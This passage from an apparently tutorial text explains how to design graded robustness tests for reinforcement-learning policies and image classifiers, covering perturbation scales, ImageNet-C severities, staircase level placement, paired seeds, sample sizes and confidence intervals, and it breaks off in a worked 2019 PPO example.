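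The tester should measure cᵢ once, in the training environment, and use the same values for every policy. Otherwise a policy that drives around more would get noisier sensors. A sensor whose readings hardly change during training needs separate treatment, because its cᵢ is close to zero and it would get almost no noise at any strength, even though a real sensor of that kind might be faulty. The scaling also doesn't account for how precisely the policy needs each reading. An error of 8 centimetres may not matter in the middle of a room but can cause a collision near a wall.

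Adding noise to a sensor reading can produce a value that a working sensor could not report. A bump switch reports only 0 or 1, so the tester should flip its reading with a set probability rather than add noise that could turn it into 0.3. If a robot reports an angle as a sine and a cosine, adding independent noise to each means that their squares no longer add up to 1. Adding the noise to the angle before computing the sine and cosine keeps them consistent.

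Physical parameters have the clearest units. A ratio to the training value is often more informative than the raw difference, because an extra 2 kilograms is a small change for a 50-kilogram robot and a large one for a 3-kilogram vacuum cleaner. A policy may tolerate halving a mass better than doubling it, or the reverse, so the two changes belong on separate axes or on opposite sides of zero.

Parameters are often linked. A metal bar that becomes twice as heavy without changing shape also becomes twice as hard to rotate. A tester who doubles the mass in the simulator but not the resistance to rotation is simulating a different bar. For Acrobot, a simulated double pendulum, Baur and colleagues changed the ratio between the lengths of its two links, which also alters its inertia and how strongly the links affect each other's motion. The length ratio is a good axis, but a tester can't tell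 from a lower score at a high ratio which of these effects caused it.

In their LunarLander tests, where a spacecraft has to land safely, Baur and colleagues increased gravity and wind together. Gravity took the values −10, −11 and −12, and wind power ranged from 0 to 25. A curve along this combined axis can show how a policy copes as both increase, but gravity and wind have to be tested separately to find out which of them lowers its performance.

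Extreme values, such as very light parts or very stiff contacts, can also make a physics simulator's calculations unstable, because it advances in small time steps. If a numerical error shoots the robot into the air, the resulting low score doesn't measure how well the policy copes with light parts.

### Distances between environments

A tester might hope to put all these perturbations on one scale by measuring how far each environment is from training. A common measure for probabilities is the total variation distance. For two distributions p and q over the same next states, it is

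TV(p, q) = ½ Σⱼ | pⱼ − qⱼ |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the row worked out above, it is 0.047. In a mixture, it grows in proportion to the mixture weight λ, so equal steps in λ are equal steps in distance.

The noise level σ describes how the program generates an environment, although Bono and colleagues call it a metric of distance between environments. Two environments generated with the same σ can be at different distances from training. In the four-state example, draws of (0.05, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01) would give a distance of 0.010, about a fifth of the earlier distance. With thousands of states, these differences mostly average out, so σ becomes a better guide to the distance.

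An environment has one such distribution for every combination of state and action, so the tester has to combine many distances into one. Taking the largest would count a change in a room that the robot never enters. An average weighted by how often the policy visits each state would exclude that change, but the distance between two environments would then depend on the policy.

Total variation also ignores how far apart the next states are. Suppose the vacuum cleaner moves exactly 20 millimetres per step on the training carpet and 19.8 on a thicker one. The two outcomes are never the same, so the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible value. If it instead runs on the training carpet but lands 4 metres from where it should be on 1% of steps, the distance is only 0.01.

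The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the thicker carpet this is 0.2 millimetres, and for the jumps it is 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 millimetres. The jumps are therefore a change 200 times larger than the carpet by Wasserstein distance, even though the carpet is the larger change by a factor of 100 under total variation.

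The Wasserstein measure suits robots better, but it requires a distance between states. This distance is easy to define if a state is only a position. If a state also includes speed and battery charge, the tester has to decide how many millimetres a 1% difference in charge should count as equal to, and a different choice could change which environment counts as further from training.

Neither distance can predict how much the return will fall. Consider a robot that earns one point per step for 200 steps. In one altered environment, it has a 1% chance at every step of falling down the stairs, after which it earns nothing. In another, each step has a 1% chance of switching a ceiling lamp that the robot cannot sense. Both have a total variation distance of 0.01, but the expected return is 200 with the lamp and only

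1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 87

with the stairs.

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no other environment at this distance could reduce the return further. On at least 99% of steps the altered environment does what the training environment would have done, and after the first exception the robot cannot earn less than zero. At a distance of 0.01, the loss could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 113 points. At 0.001 the loss is at most 19 points, which is a more useful bound, but few graded tests stay that close to training.

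Changes of equal size can even have opposite effects on difficulty. In one of Bono and colleagues' Pac-Man variants, a ghost moves towards Pac-Man with probability p and otherwise picks uniformly among its other legal moves. When the ghost has two legal moves, p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 are both at a total variation distance of 0.2 from a random ghost. At 0.7 the ghost tends to chase Pac-Man, while at 0.3 it tends to move away, which should make the game easier.

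Wasserstein distance has the same weakness. A push of 2 centimetres is harmless in the middle of a room and serious at the top of the stairs. It is therefore best to label an axis with the quantity the tester changed and to report a distance as additional information.

### Checks before using an axis

At strength zero, the test environment should be the same as the training environment. The Pac-Man ghost's parameter p doesn't meet this requirement, because at p = 0 the ghost never takes the move towards Pac-Man. The ghost is random at p = 0.5 when it has two legal moves, but at p = 0.25 when it has four. At p = 0.3, one of the values that Bono and colleagues used, it therefore chases Pac-Man less than a random ghost would in a corridor, and more than a random ghost would at a four-way junction. This isn't a problem in their experiments, because they treat each value as a separate game. A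 tester who wants a graded scale could use a mixture of a random ghost and a chasing one, as in the Pong variant.

The simplest way to check the zero point is to run the original simulator and the perturbed one at strength zero, with the same policy and random seeds. The episodes should match step for step. If they don't, the perturbation code may be drawing random numbers even at strength zero, which changes all later draws in the environment. Giving that code its own random number generator fixes this. Comparing average returns is a weaker check because variation between episodes can hide a small error.

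If the developers varied a parameter during training, there is no single training value to use as strength zero. For a policy trained with friction between 0.2 and 1.1, as in RobustRLlib, the tester can treat the whole range as strength zero and define the strength of a new value as its distance outside that range.

The task must also stay the same. In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) test simulated robot hands that play the piano. They add noise to the policy's observations of the hands and the piano, but not to the fingering targets. If the targets were noisy too, the policy might match them perfectly and still get a low score for playing the wrong keys.

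A perturbation can change rewards even if nobody edits the reward function. The piano reward includes a penalty for using too much energy in the joints. Under stronger gravity, holding up the hands may take more energy, so the return could fall even if the robot played every note correctly. Xu and colleagues also report an F1 score, which measures whether the robot presses the right keys, so a tester can use it to distinguish worse playing from a larger energy penalty. Noise injection can also change rewards. In Pac-Man, an agent gets 500 points for finishing the game, and if the table of states includes finished games, a random jump could give the agent those points without it earning them.

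The rules for ending an episode need the same attention. Many walking simulations stop when the robot's body drops below a fixed height, on the assumption that it has fallen. If the tester shortens the legs, the robot may be below that height while still walking.

Finally, the perturbation should change only the intended part of the environment. The tester can check this one step at a time by putting the original and perturbed simulators in the same state, giving both the same action, and comparing the next states, rewards and observations. If the perturbation adds sensor noise, only the observations should differ. If it alters friction, the next states may differ, but the same state should still produce the same observation.

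This comparison should cover strong perturbations as well as weak ones. Software often clips sensor readings to a permitted range. If a distance sensor can report only 0 to 200 centimetres, an object at 190 centimetres cannot appear more than 10 centimetres too far away, however much noise the tester adds. At high strengths the actual error is smaller than the labelled strength, and the curve may level off because the perturbation has stopped growing. Recording the error that reaches the policy at each level shows whether this has happened.

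## Choosing the strength levels

Once an axis has a sound zero point, the tester has to choose the lowest strength above zero, the highest strength, the spacing between levels and the number of levels. That order is easiest because the spacing and number of levels depend on the width of the range.

The lowest level should be a change that the policy can probably handle. If performance has already collapsed there, as it had for HalfCheetah with noisy observations at 0.10, the curve doesn't show where it began to fall. The highest level should be the point where the policy has clearly failed or where no stronger change is plausible, whichever comes first.

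### Grounds for a scale

The best evidence of what is plausible comes from measurements taken where the policy will be used. Suppose the manufacturer of the vacuum cleaner measures the noise of its distance sensor in 200 homes and finds a standard deviation of 3 centimetres in the median home and above 6 in one home out of twenty. Both figures make good levels, because readers can relate the scores to the noise in a typical home and in an unusually noisy one.

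Data sheets and manufacturing tolerances are easier to get but harder to interpret. A tolerance of ±3 centimetres may mean that the factory rejects any sensor with a larger error, or that 3 centimetres is three standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1 centimetre. Tolerances usually describe new parts, so they leave out the effects of dust and wear. They can also combine noise with fixed offsets, such as the error from mounting a sensor 2 centimetres too far back.

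Testers without measurements sometimes borrow a scale from an earlier paper. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) took the size of the noise on simulated robots' positions and velocities from a 2023 study. On Ant-v2, a four-legged robot, this noise made the task much harder than earlier results had suggested. They trained their policies in the noise, so the results are not degradation curves, but a graded test could have the same problem. Noise of the same size can disturb a robot more if, for example, the simulator adds it more often.

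A tester can also look for the strength at which a person or a reference controller fails. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for images in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They showed 7,718 people corrupted photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to pick one of 16 categories. For a robot, the reference could be a person steering by the same sensor readings, or a simple hand-written controller. A policy may do better than the reference, so the strength at which the reference fails is not a strict upper limit. In the image experiment, a few networks slightly beat the human average at some levels.

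The data can also set a limit, which is half the distance between the closest two images from different categories. At that strength, both images can turn into the image halfway between them, and no classifier can give that image both labels. Risse and colleagues, who suggested looking at the distance between categories, found that the closest such pair in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 0.27 apart under the per-pixel measure, which puts the limit at about 0.135. A larger sample could contain a closer pair, but the largest strength usually tested on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is only about 0.03.

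Policies have a similar limit where nearby states call for different actions. Suppose the vacuum cleaner must turn when a wall is 10 centimetres away and should drive on when it is 30 centimetres away. If the sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres in either direction, a reading of 20 could come from either distance. A policy that uses only the current reading will sometimes act wrongly, though one with memory could average several readings.

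Finally, the tester can run a small pilot, with perhaps ten episodes at each of a few widely spaced strengths, to find where the policy's score starts to fall and where it reaches the level of random behaviour. The main test can then concentrate on the strengths between those two points. But a pilot can't show which strengths matter in use. If the policy copes with noise up to 10 centimetres and the worst home has 7, the curve over the relevant range will be flat, which is still what the manufacturer needs to know. Testing a few levels above 7 centimetres would show how much margin there is.

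### Axes with a natural end

On some axes, raising the strength level beyond a certain point no longer adds noise. In the five-action grid worlds of Baur and colleagues, that point is a replacement probability of 0.8, where every action is equally likely. For |A| actions it is (|A| − 1)/|A|, or 0.75 with four actions and 0.95 with twenty.

The end point suggests a better unit:

u = p_rand · |A| / (|A| − 1)

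The value u is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the environment discards the policy's action and draws one from all the actions equally. With five actions, a replacement probability of 0.4 gives u = 0.5. With two actions it gives u = 0.8, so the same replacement probability takes away much more of the policy's control.

A natural end also helps check the code. Baur and colleagues scale their returns so that a uniformly random policy scores 0, and all their methods converge to 0 at p_rand = 0.8. If two policies still differ clearly at that point, the program is not replacing actions as intended.

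The natural maximum for the probability of flipping the vacuum cleaner's bump switch reading is 0.5, where the reading contains no information about whether the robot has hit something. At a probability of 1, the switch is always wrong, as if it were wired backwards, and that fault deserves a separate test. Gravity has no natural maximum, so its highest level has to be chosen on one of the grounds above.

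### The five severities of ImageNet-C

Many later image benchmarks follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Each corruption has five severities because, they say, corruptions occur at varying intensities in the world. This is a good reason to have several levels, but it doesn't explain the values they chose.

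YAMLE, a software library, includes an adapted copy of the code with the values for each severity. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Corruption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation), large images | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise, images up to 32 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brightness (amount added), large images | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
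| Contrast (share kept), large images | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Level 3 noise is more than twice as strong on large images as on small ones, so the same level number can mean different strengths even for a single corruption. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, also found that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

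Some severity scales combine several changes. Fog has one setting for thickness and another for patchiness, and only the patchiness changes between levels 3 and 4. For colour saturation, an extra corruption outside the main fifteen, levels 1 and 2 reduce the saturation while levels 3 to 5 increase it. A classifier could therefore do worse at level 2 than at level 3 without anything being wrong, because the two levels change the image in opposite directions.

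Later results suggest that the range suits some purposes better than others. *PRIME* (2021), which proposes a way of training on randomly altered images, reports that an ordinary network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version falls from 95.0% on clean images to 87.4%, 81.7%, 75.7%, 68.3% and 56.7% at the five severities, averaged over the corruptions. Guessing would give 10%, so average accuracy is well above chance even at level 5. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, left out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hid the object.

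The choice of top level also affects how useful a training method appears. On ImageNet, the method in *PRIME* beat a rival by 3.4 points at level 4 and by 5.5 points at level 5. A benchmark that stopped at level 3 would not have shown either gain.

Shen and colleagues object to fixed parameter values altogether. Brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one, so the same setting can have opposite effects. They instead drew settings at random from the whole range and measured how much visual information each image had lost, using an existing index of image quality called VIF:

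Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Shen and colleagues then grouped the images by Δ, which is 0 for an intact image and 1 when nothing visible remains. By this measure, the five severities of ImageNet-C left much of the range untested. VIF works only for changes to pixel values, not for rotations or other geometric changes. An even spread from 0 to 1 may also include many images that no working camera would produce. Their method allows other weightings, such as more images with heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic.

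Someone testing a policy can use the same procedure by drawing settings at random, recording the error that reaches the policy, and grouping the episodes by that error. This is most useful when a setting's effect varies between episodes.

### Levels set by the failures of existing models

Benchmark designers sometimes raise the strength until existing models do clearly worse but a person can still recognise the content. This makes the levels informative but some conclusions circular. Suppose a designer picks four levels of sensor noise at which today's standard policy succeeds in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of episodes. Reporting that the standard policy has lost most of its performance by level 4 then only repeats the designer's choice.

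The problem grows when a benchmark combines axes. A policy might fail at 12 centimetres of sensor noise and at three times normal gravity. If the designer ends each axis at the point of failure, triple gravity counts as much in the overall score as noise from a dusty sensor, even though a vacuum cleaner will never operate in triple gravity.

Designers may also drop an axis because existing policies show no loss on it. The test then covers only the known weaknesses of those policies. A new policy with different weaknesses will look more robust, because the test leaves out the axes on which it would fail.

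A pilot is still a sensible way to decide where to measure. The tester can avoid most of the circularity by running the pilot on a policy that isn't part of the comparison and by reporting results in physical units. Reporting that success falls to 50% at 13 centimetres, rather than at level 3, keeps the result informative whoever chose the levels.

### Comparing levels on different axes

A level's number gives only its position on its own axis, so level 3 on one axis may be stronger or weaker than level 3 on another. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from level 3. Shot noise, which imitates a camera that catches too few photons, did so only from level 4. This doesn't show that CLIP copes better with shot noise, because level 3 shot noise may be weaker than level 3 Gaussian noise.

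Shot noise and Gaussian noise can both be measured by the standard deviation they add to a pixel's brightness. In the YAMLE code, shot noise at level 3 gives a pixel of brightness x a standard deviation of √(x/12). This is 0.20 for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) and 0.09 for a dark pixel (x = 0.1), while Gaussian noise at level 3 has a standard deviation of 0.18 at any brightness. So even in the same unit, shot noise at level 3 is stronger than Gaussian noise in the brighter parts of a photograph and weaker in the darker parts.

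Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a baseline model instead. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate at severity s of corruption c, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ B(1, c) + … + B(5, c) ]

where B is the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012. They then average the 15 values. ResNet-50, a later network, has a corruption error of 57% for brightness and 89% for glass blur, so it improved on AlexNet far more for brightness. The division adjusts for the fact that fog, for example, is usually harder than brighter light.

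They write that "any baseline will do", and any baseline does put the errors on a common footing. The ranking of two classifiers can depend on which one the tester uses, however:

| | Error in fog | Error in bright light | Plain average | Average after division by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Classifier A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Classifier B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

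A has the lower plain average, but B scores better after the division because an error in bright light then counts twice as much as one in fog. If the baseline had performed equally well in both conditions, A would still score better.

Another remedy is to match levels by their effect on people. Shen and colleagues found that several types of noise affected people about equally but affected networks differently. Levels matched this way allow a comparison between networks and people, but they are not equally hard for a network.

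For a policy that will be deployed, matching by frequency is often more practical. The tester measures each disturbance in the field and sets one level on every axis at the strength that only one home in twenty exceeds. A low score at that level on any axis then means trouble in about 5% of homes. This requires field data for every axis, and it is hard to see where that data would come from for some corruptions, such as the checkerboards and concentric sine waves that *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) added to the image tests.

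### Spacing and number of levels

Linear spacing adds the same amount at each level, and geometric spacing multiplies by the same factor. For n levels from σ₁ to σₙ, the geometric factor is

r = (σₙ / σ₁)^(1/(n − 1))

For Gaussian noise on large images, ImageNet-C uses five levels from 0.08 to 0.38. A geometric scale over that range has a ratio of r = 4.75^(1/4) ≈ 1.48 and gives 0.08, 0.12, 0.17, 0.26 and 0.38, almost the published values. Linear spacing would give 0.08, 0.155, 0.23, 0.305 and 0.38, with fewer levels at the weak end. ImageNet-C's brightness levels are evenly spaced.

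Geometric spacing suits an axis when the tester knows only roughly how much perturbation the policy tolerates. For HalfCheetah with noisy observations, levels of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10 would have put three measurements in the range where the return collapsed. A geometric scale never reaches zero, so the tester has to add the training environment as a separate level.

The same applies to small probabilities in long episodes. With 200-step episodes, a replacement probability of 0.001 affects at least one action in 18% of episodes, 0.005 in 63%, and 0.02 in 98%. A linear scale of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would start at an average of 40 replaced actions per episode, which may already be far beyond what the policy can tolerate. Linear spacing works better over a narrow range or near a natural limit of the scale, where the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 matters more than their ratio.

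The number of levels depends on how precisely the tester needs to locate the threshold strength. If success is above 50% at one level and below it at the next, the threshold lies between them, apart from sampling error. With levels that double each time, the tester knows it to within a factor of 2, and covering 1.5 to 24 centimetres takes five levels. Narrowing the factor to √2, or about 1.4, takes nine. The tester can save episodes by starting with the doublings and adding levels only in the interval where success drops below 50%.

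Two or three levels should lie in the range where the success rate falls. If success is 90% at one level and 5% at the next, the tester can't tell whether the policy declines gradually between them or fails abruptly at a particular strength.

### Placing levels as the test runs

A staircase chooses each strength from the result of the previous episode. In its simplest form, the strength goes up one step after a success and down one step after a failure. It therefore hovers around the strength at which successes and failures are equally common. Suppose an episode counts as a success if the vacuum cleaner cleans 90% of the floor with no more than two collisions. The tester starts with sensor noise of 4 centimetres and moves in steps of 4:

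| Episode | Noise (cm) | Result | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | success | |
| 2 | 8 | success | |
| 3 | 12 | success | |
| 4 | 16 | failure | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | success | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | failure | 16 |
| 7 | 12 | failure | |
| 8 | 8 | success | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | success | |
| 10 | 16 | failure | 16 |

A turning point is a strength at which the staircase changes direction. The tester discards the first one, because it depends on the starting strength, and averages the rest to get (12 + 16 + 8 + 16)/4 = 13 centimetres. Ten episodes give only a rough estimate, and a second staircase could easily give one a few centimetres away.

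Changing the rule changes the success rate at which the staircase settles. If the strength goes up only after two successes in a row and down after any failure, the staircase settles where the probability of two successes in a row is one half. At that point p² = 0.5, so the success rate p is about 0.71. The policy's success rate in the training environment must exceed the target rate, or the staircase will sink to zero strength and stay there.

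Staircases also assume that the curve is monotone, so that success never becomes more likely as the strength rises. Suppose the axis is how often someone pushes a walking robot. The robot might cope with one push per second, fall at two because the pushes match the rhythm of its steps, and cope again at four. A staircase that starts at one push per second will settle between one and two, and the tester won't learn that the robot recovers at four. Testing a few widely spaced levels beforehand would reveal this.

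Bayesian placement uses all the earlier results to choose the next strength. The tester lists possible thresholds, gives each a probability and assumes a shape for the curve. Suppose the threshold, where the policy succeeds 50% of the time, is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16 centimetres. Suppose also that the success rate is 90% at strengths 4 centimetres or more below the threshold and 10% at strengths 4 centimetres or more above it. If an episode at 12 centimetres succeeds, the probability of that result was 0.1 for a threshold of 8 centimetres, 0.5 for 12 and 0.9 for 16. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.5, gives the new probabilities of the three thresholds, which are 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60.

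The program then calculates how much one more episode at each strength would reduce the uncertainty on average. Another episode at 12 centimetres would reduce it by 0.22 bits and one at 16 by 0.14, so the program stays at 12. The simple staircase would have moved up to 16. The Bayesian method usually needs fewer episodes, but only if the assumed shape is about right. If the program assumes that the policy fails 10% of the time for reasons unrelated to noise, but the true rate is 20%, its estimates will be off.

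Both methods concentrate on one part of the curve and test different policies at different strengths, so they are better for a pilot than for a comparison of policies. For the main test, the tester should use the same fixed levels for every policy. The tester should also run new episodes, because the pilot's results influenced the choice of levels.

### A worked scale for a distance sensor

For the vacuum cleaner's distance sensor, the axis is the standard deviation of noise drawn afresh for each reading. The simulated sensor was perfect during training, so zero is the training environment. Suppose the data sheet gives 1.5 centimetres for a new sensor and, as above, the field measurements are 3 centimetres in the median home and more than 6 in one home out of twenty. These values double each time, and doubling twice more adds levels at 12 and 24 centimetres.

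The staircase put the 50% point near 13 centimetres. In ten further pilot episodes at 24 centimetres the robot succeeds once, so there is little reason to test higher levels. The success rate probably falls between 6 and 24 centimetres, so the tester adds one level between 6 and 12, at √(6 × 12) ≈ 8.5, and one between 12 and 24, at √(12 × 24) ≈ 17.

| Noise (cm) | Reason for the level |
|---|---|
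| 0 | Training environment |
| 1.5 | New sensor, from the data sheet |
| 3 | Median home |
| 6 | Exceeded in one home out of twenty |
| 8.5, 12 and 17 | Expected range of the fall |
| 24 | Near-total failure in the pilot |

At 100 episodes per level, the test takes 800 episodes for each policy. The tester should also check the strongest level for clipping, because the sensor can't report a negative distance. When a wall is 10 centimetres away and the noise has a standard deviation of 24 centimetres, about a third of the readings would fall below zero, and the software sets them to zero. This clipping reduces the actual standard deviation to about 17 centimetres and makes the wall appear 5 centimetres too far away on average. Because that offset is a different fault from noise, the tester should report the measured error near walls alongside the nominal 24 centimetres.

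## Running the test and summarising the curve

The worked scale for the vacuum cleaner has eight levels, from no sensor noise to 24 centimetres. A dip in the resulting curve could be a real effect of the noise or a few unlucky episodes, and a good curve could come from a good training method or from one lucky training run. The following procedure helps to tell these apart:

1. Freeze the policy and switch off all learning.
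2. Fix the levels, the number of episodes and the main summary figure before looking at any results.
3. Draw up one list of random seeds and use it at every level and for every policy.
4. Run the episodes and store the return, length and outcome of each one.
5. Repeat the test with several policies that the same training method produced in independent runs.
6. Average the episodes of each policy first, then calculate a mean and an interval across policies.

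*RobustRLlib* follows much the same procedure, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition.

Freezing a policy means fixing the scaling of its inputs as well as its network's weights. Many training programs rescale each sensor reading using a running average of past readings. If that average keeps updating during the test, noisy readings will change the scaling, so the policy tested at 24 centimetres will differ from the one tested at zero. Some algorithms also choose actions partly at random to explore, and the tester has to decide whether to keep this randomness. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024) switched it off for SAC to make the comparison with other algorithms fair.

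### Reusing random seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the tester reuses the seeds, episode 17 starts with the furniture in the same places at every level. The program can also match the sensor errors across levels by drawing one set with a standard deviation of 1 and multiplying it by σ. Each error at σ = 12 centimetres is then twice the corresponding error at σ = 6 centimetres.

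This makes differences between levels easier to measure. Suppose the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes at 6 centimetres and in 70 of 100 at 8.5. With different seeds at each level, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of 6.1 points. With shared seeds, the tester can compare the episodes one by one. If 13 of them succeeded only at 6 centimetres and 3 succeeded only at 8.5, the standard error is

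√(13 + 3 − 10²/100) / 100 = 0.039

or 3.9 points. The difference is now more than two and a half standard errors instead of fewer than two.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule that pairing two sets of results by seed multiplies the standard error of their difference by √(1 − ρ), if the sets have equal variance and a correlation of ρ across seeds. Sharma compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds, and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when the calculation treated the runs as independent.

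Those results come from one simulator, and the seeds controlled the training as well as the test. In a graded test the correlation may be lower, because two episodes diverge once the robot acts differently. It drops further if the sensor noise shares a random number generator with the rest of the simulator, which is another reason to give the perturbation code its own generator. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

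A drawback of shared seeds is that the whole curve will be too high if the list happens to contain easy starting positions. With independent episodes, a standard error of 4.0 points at each of five levels gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the average across levels. If the errors at different levels have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 3.1 points. The tester should therefore average each seed's results across the levels and calculate the interval from the variation between seeds.

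### Variation between policies and between episodes

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce policies of very different quality, because each network starts from random weights and learns from random episodes. Suppose a tester trains m policies and runs each for n episodes. The variance of the overall mean is then

τ²/m + s²/(m n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the policies' true averages and s is the standard deviation of one policy's episodes. More episodes reduce only the part with s.

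Suppose a training method produces policies whose success rates average 80%, with a standard deviation τ of 10 points between policies. The tester has 500 episodes to run at one level. Running them all with one policy estimates the method's average with a standard error of about 10 points, nearly all of it from the choice of policy. Running 50 episodes with each of ten policies reduces the standard error to 3.6 points.

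Which variation matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A manufacturer that has already chosen the policy it will ship needs many episodes with that policy, but no other training runs. A researcher who claims that one algorithm is more robust than another needs many training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers the further training of already trained models, likewise bases sample sizes on the spread between training runs. At the spread it measured, establishing a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs for each method, and a gain of 2 points takes about a hundred.

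A single shaded band around an average curve can hide whether the policies perform alike or differ from one another. If ten policies average 50% success at some perturbation level, each may succeed half the time, or five may always succeed and five always fail. In the second case, the manufacturer can test all ten and ship one of the five that succeed. The tester can show which case applies by plotting each policy's curve as a thin line behind the average.

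The spread between the policies' measured averages overstates τ because it includes random variation from the episodes. In the example with 50 episodes per policy, the measured averages would have a standard deviation of about 11.4 points, compared with 10 for the true averages.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose the tester wants to know whether one fixed policy, with a success rate of 90%, is better than another with 80%. Two choices determine the number of episodes. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, usually 80%. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of independent episodes per policy is

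n = ( 1.96 √(2 p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 0.9 and 0.8, the top of the fraction is (0.99 + 0.42)² = 1.99 and the bottom is 0.01, so each policy needs 199 episodes. For both policies at all eight levels, that makes 3,184.

With 100 episodes per level, as in the worked scale, the chance of detecting this difference is only about 51%. With 20 episodes it is about one in seven. Detecting a smaller difference, 90% against 85%, takes 686 episodes per policy. Differences in the middle of the curve also take more episodes to detect, because success rates vary most near 50%. Telling 55% from 45% takes 392 episodes per policy.

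If a tester compares two equal policies at eight levels, using independent seeds and a 5% significance threshold at each level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Dividing the threshold by eight brings that chance back to about 5%, but detecting a difference between 90% and 80% success then takes 325 episodes instead of 199. The tester can avoid the extra episodes by choosing one level, or one summary of the whole curve, as the main comparison in advance.

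### Intervals from a few policies

Papers often print a mean followed by "±" and a number, which can be a standard deviation or the half-width of a confidence interval. The standard deviation describes how much the policies differ from one another, while the interval describes how uncertain their mean is. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual formula for a 95% interval,

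mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √n

where n is the number of independent training runs. The 1.96 assumes many runs. With five, the correct multiplier for normally distributed scores is 2.78, which makes the interval 42% wider.

Even a correct interval can mislead when it is computed from very few policies. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained policies with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. On average, the half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. In two environments the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

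Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. A program draws a new sample of policies from the ones tested, with repetition allowed, calculates its mean and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means is the interval. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but with only five policies, researchers can't tell how bad a sixth might be. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often with few seeds. It recommends at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, which few laboratories could run at every level of a graded test.

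Success rates near 0% or 100% need a different interval. If the vacuum cleaner succeeds in all 100 episodes, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval, which allows for successes or failures that a short test would miss, runs from 96.3% to 100%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each variant of its algorithm with the same 50 seeds, took differences seed by seed and calculated bootstrap intervals for means. It used Wilson intervals for the proportion of training runs that learned to reach the second phase of a task, where 50 successes out of 50 gave an interval from 92.9% to 100%.

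### A worked example from 2019

In 2019, researchers commonly judged a training algorithm by the return its policies earned during training. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such policies still worked when conditions changed. They used five simulated tasks. In three tests they added noise to the observations, the actions or physical parameters such as wind. In a fourth they drew new physical parameters at the start of each episode and held them fixed until it ended. They trained 12 policies with each training method and ran each policy for 20 episodes per condition.

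One comparison used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Ordinary PPO had trained without noise, while the other version had trained with action noise of 0.2. Both then faced three levels of action noise:

| Action noise | Ordinary PPO | PPO trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,678.8 | 3,596.5 |
| 0.2 | 2,096.3 | 3,044.0 |
| 0.4 | 919.7 | 1,951.5 |

At a noise level of 0.2, the "±" figures in the paper are 570 and 526. If these are standard deviations across the 12 policies, the difference of 948 has a standard error of about 224, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference of 82 at zero noise is about half a standard error.

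Each curve has several possible summaries:

| Summary | Ordinary PPO | PPO trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 1,339 | 1,718 |
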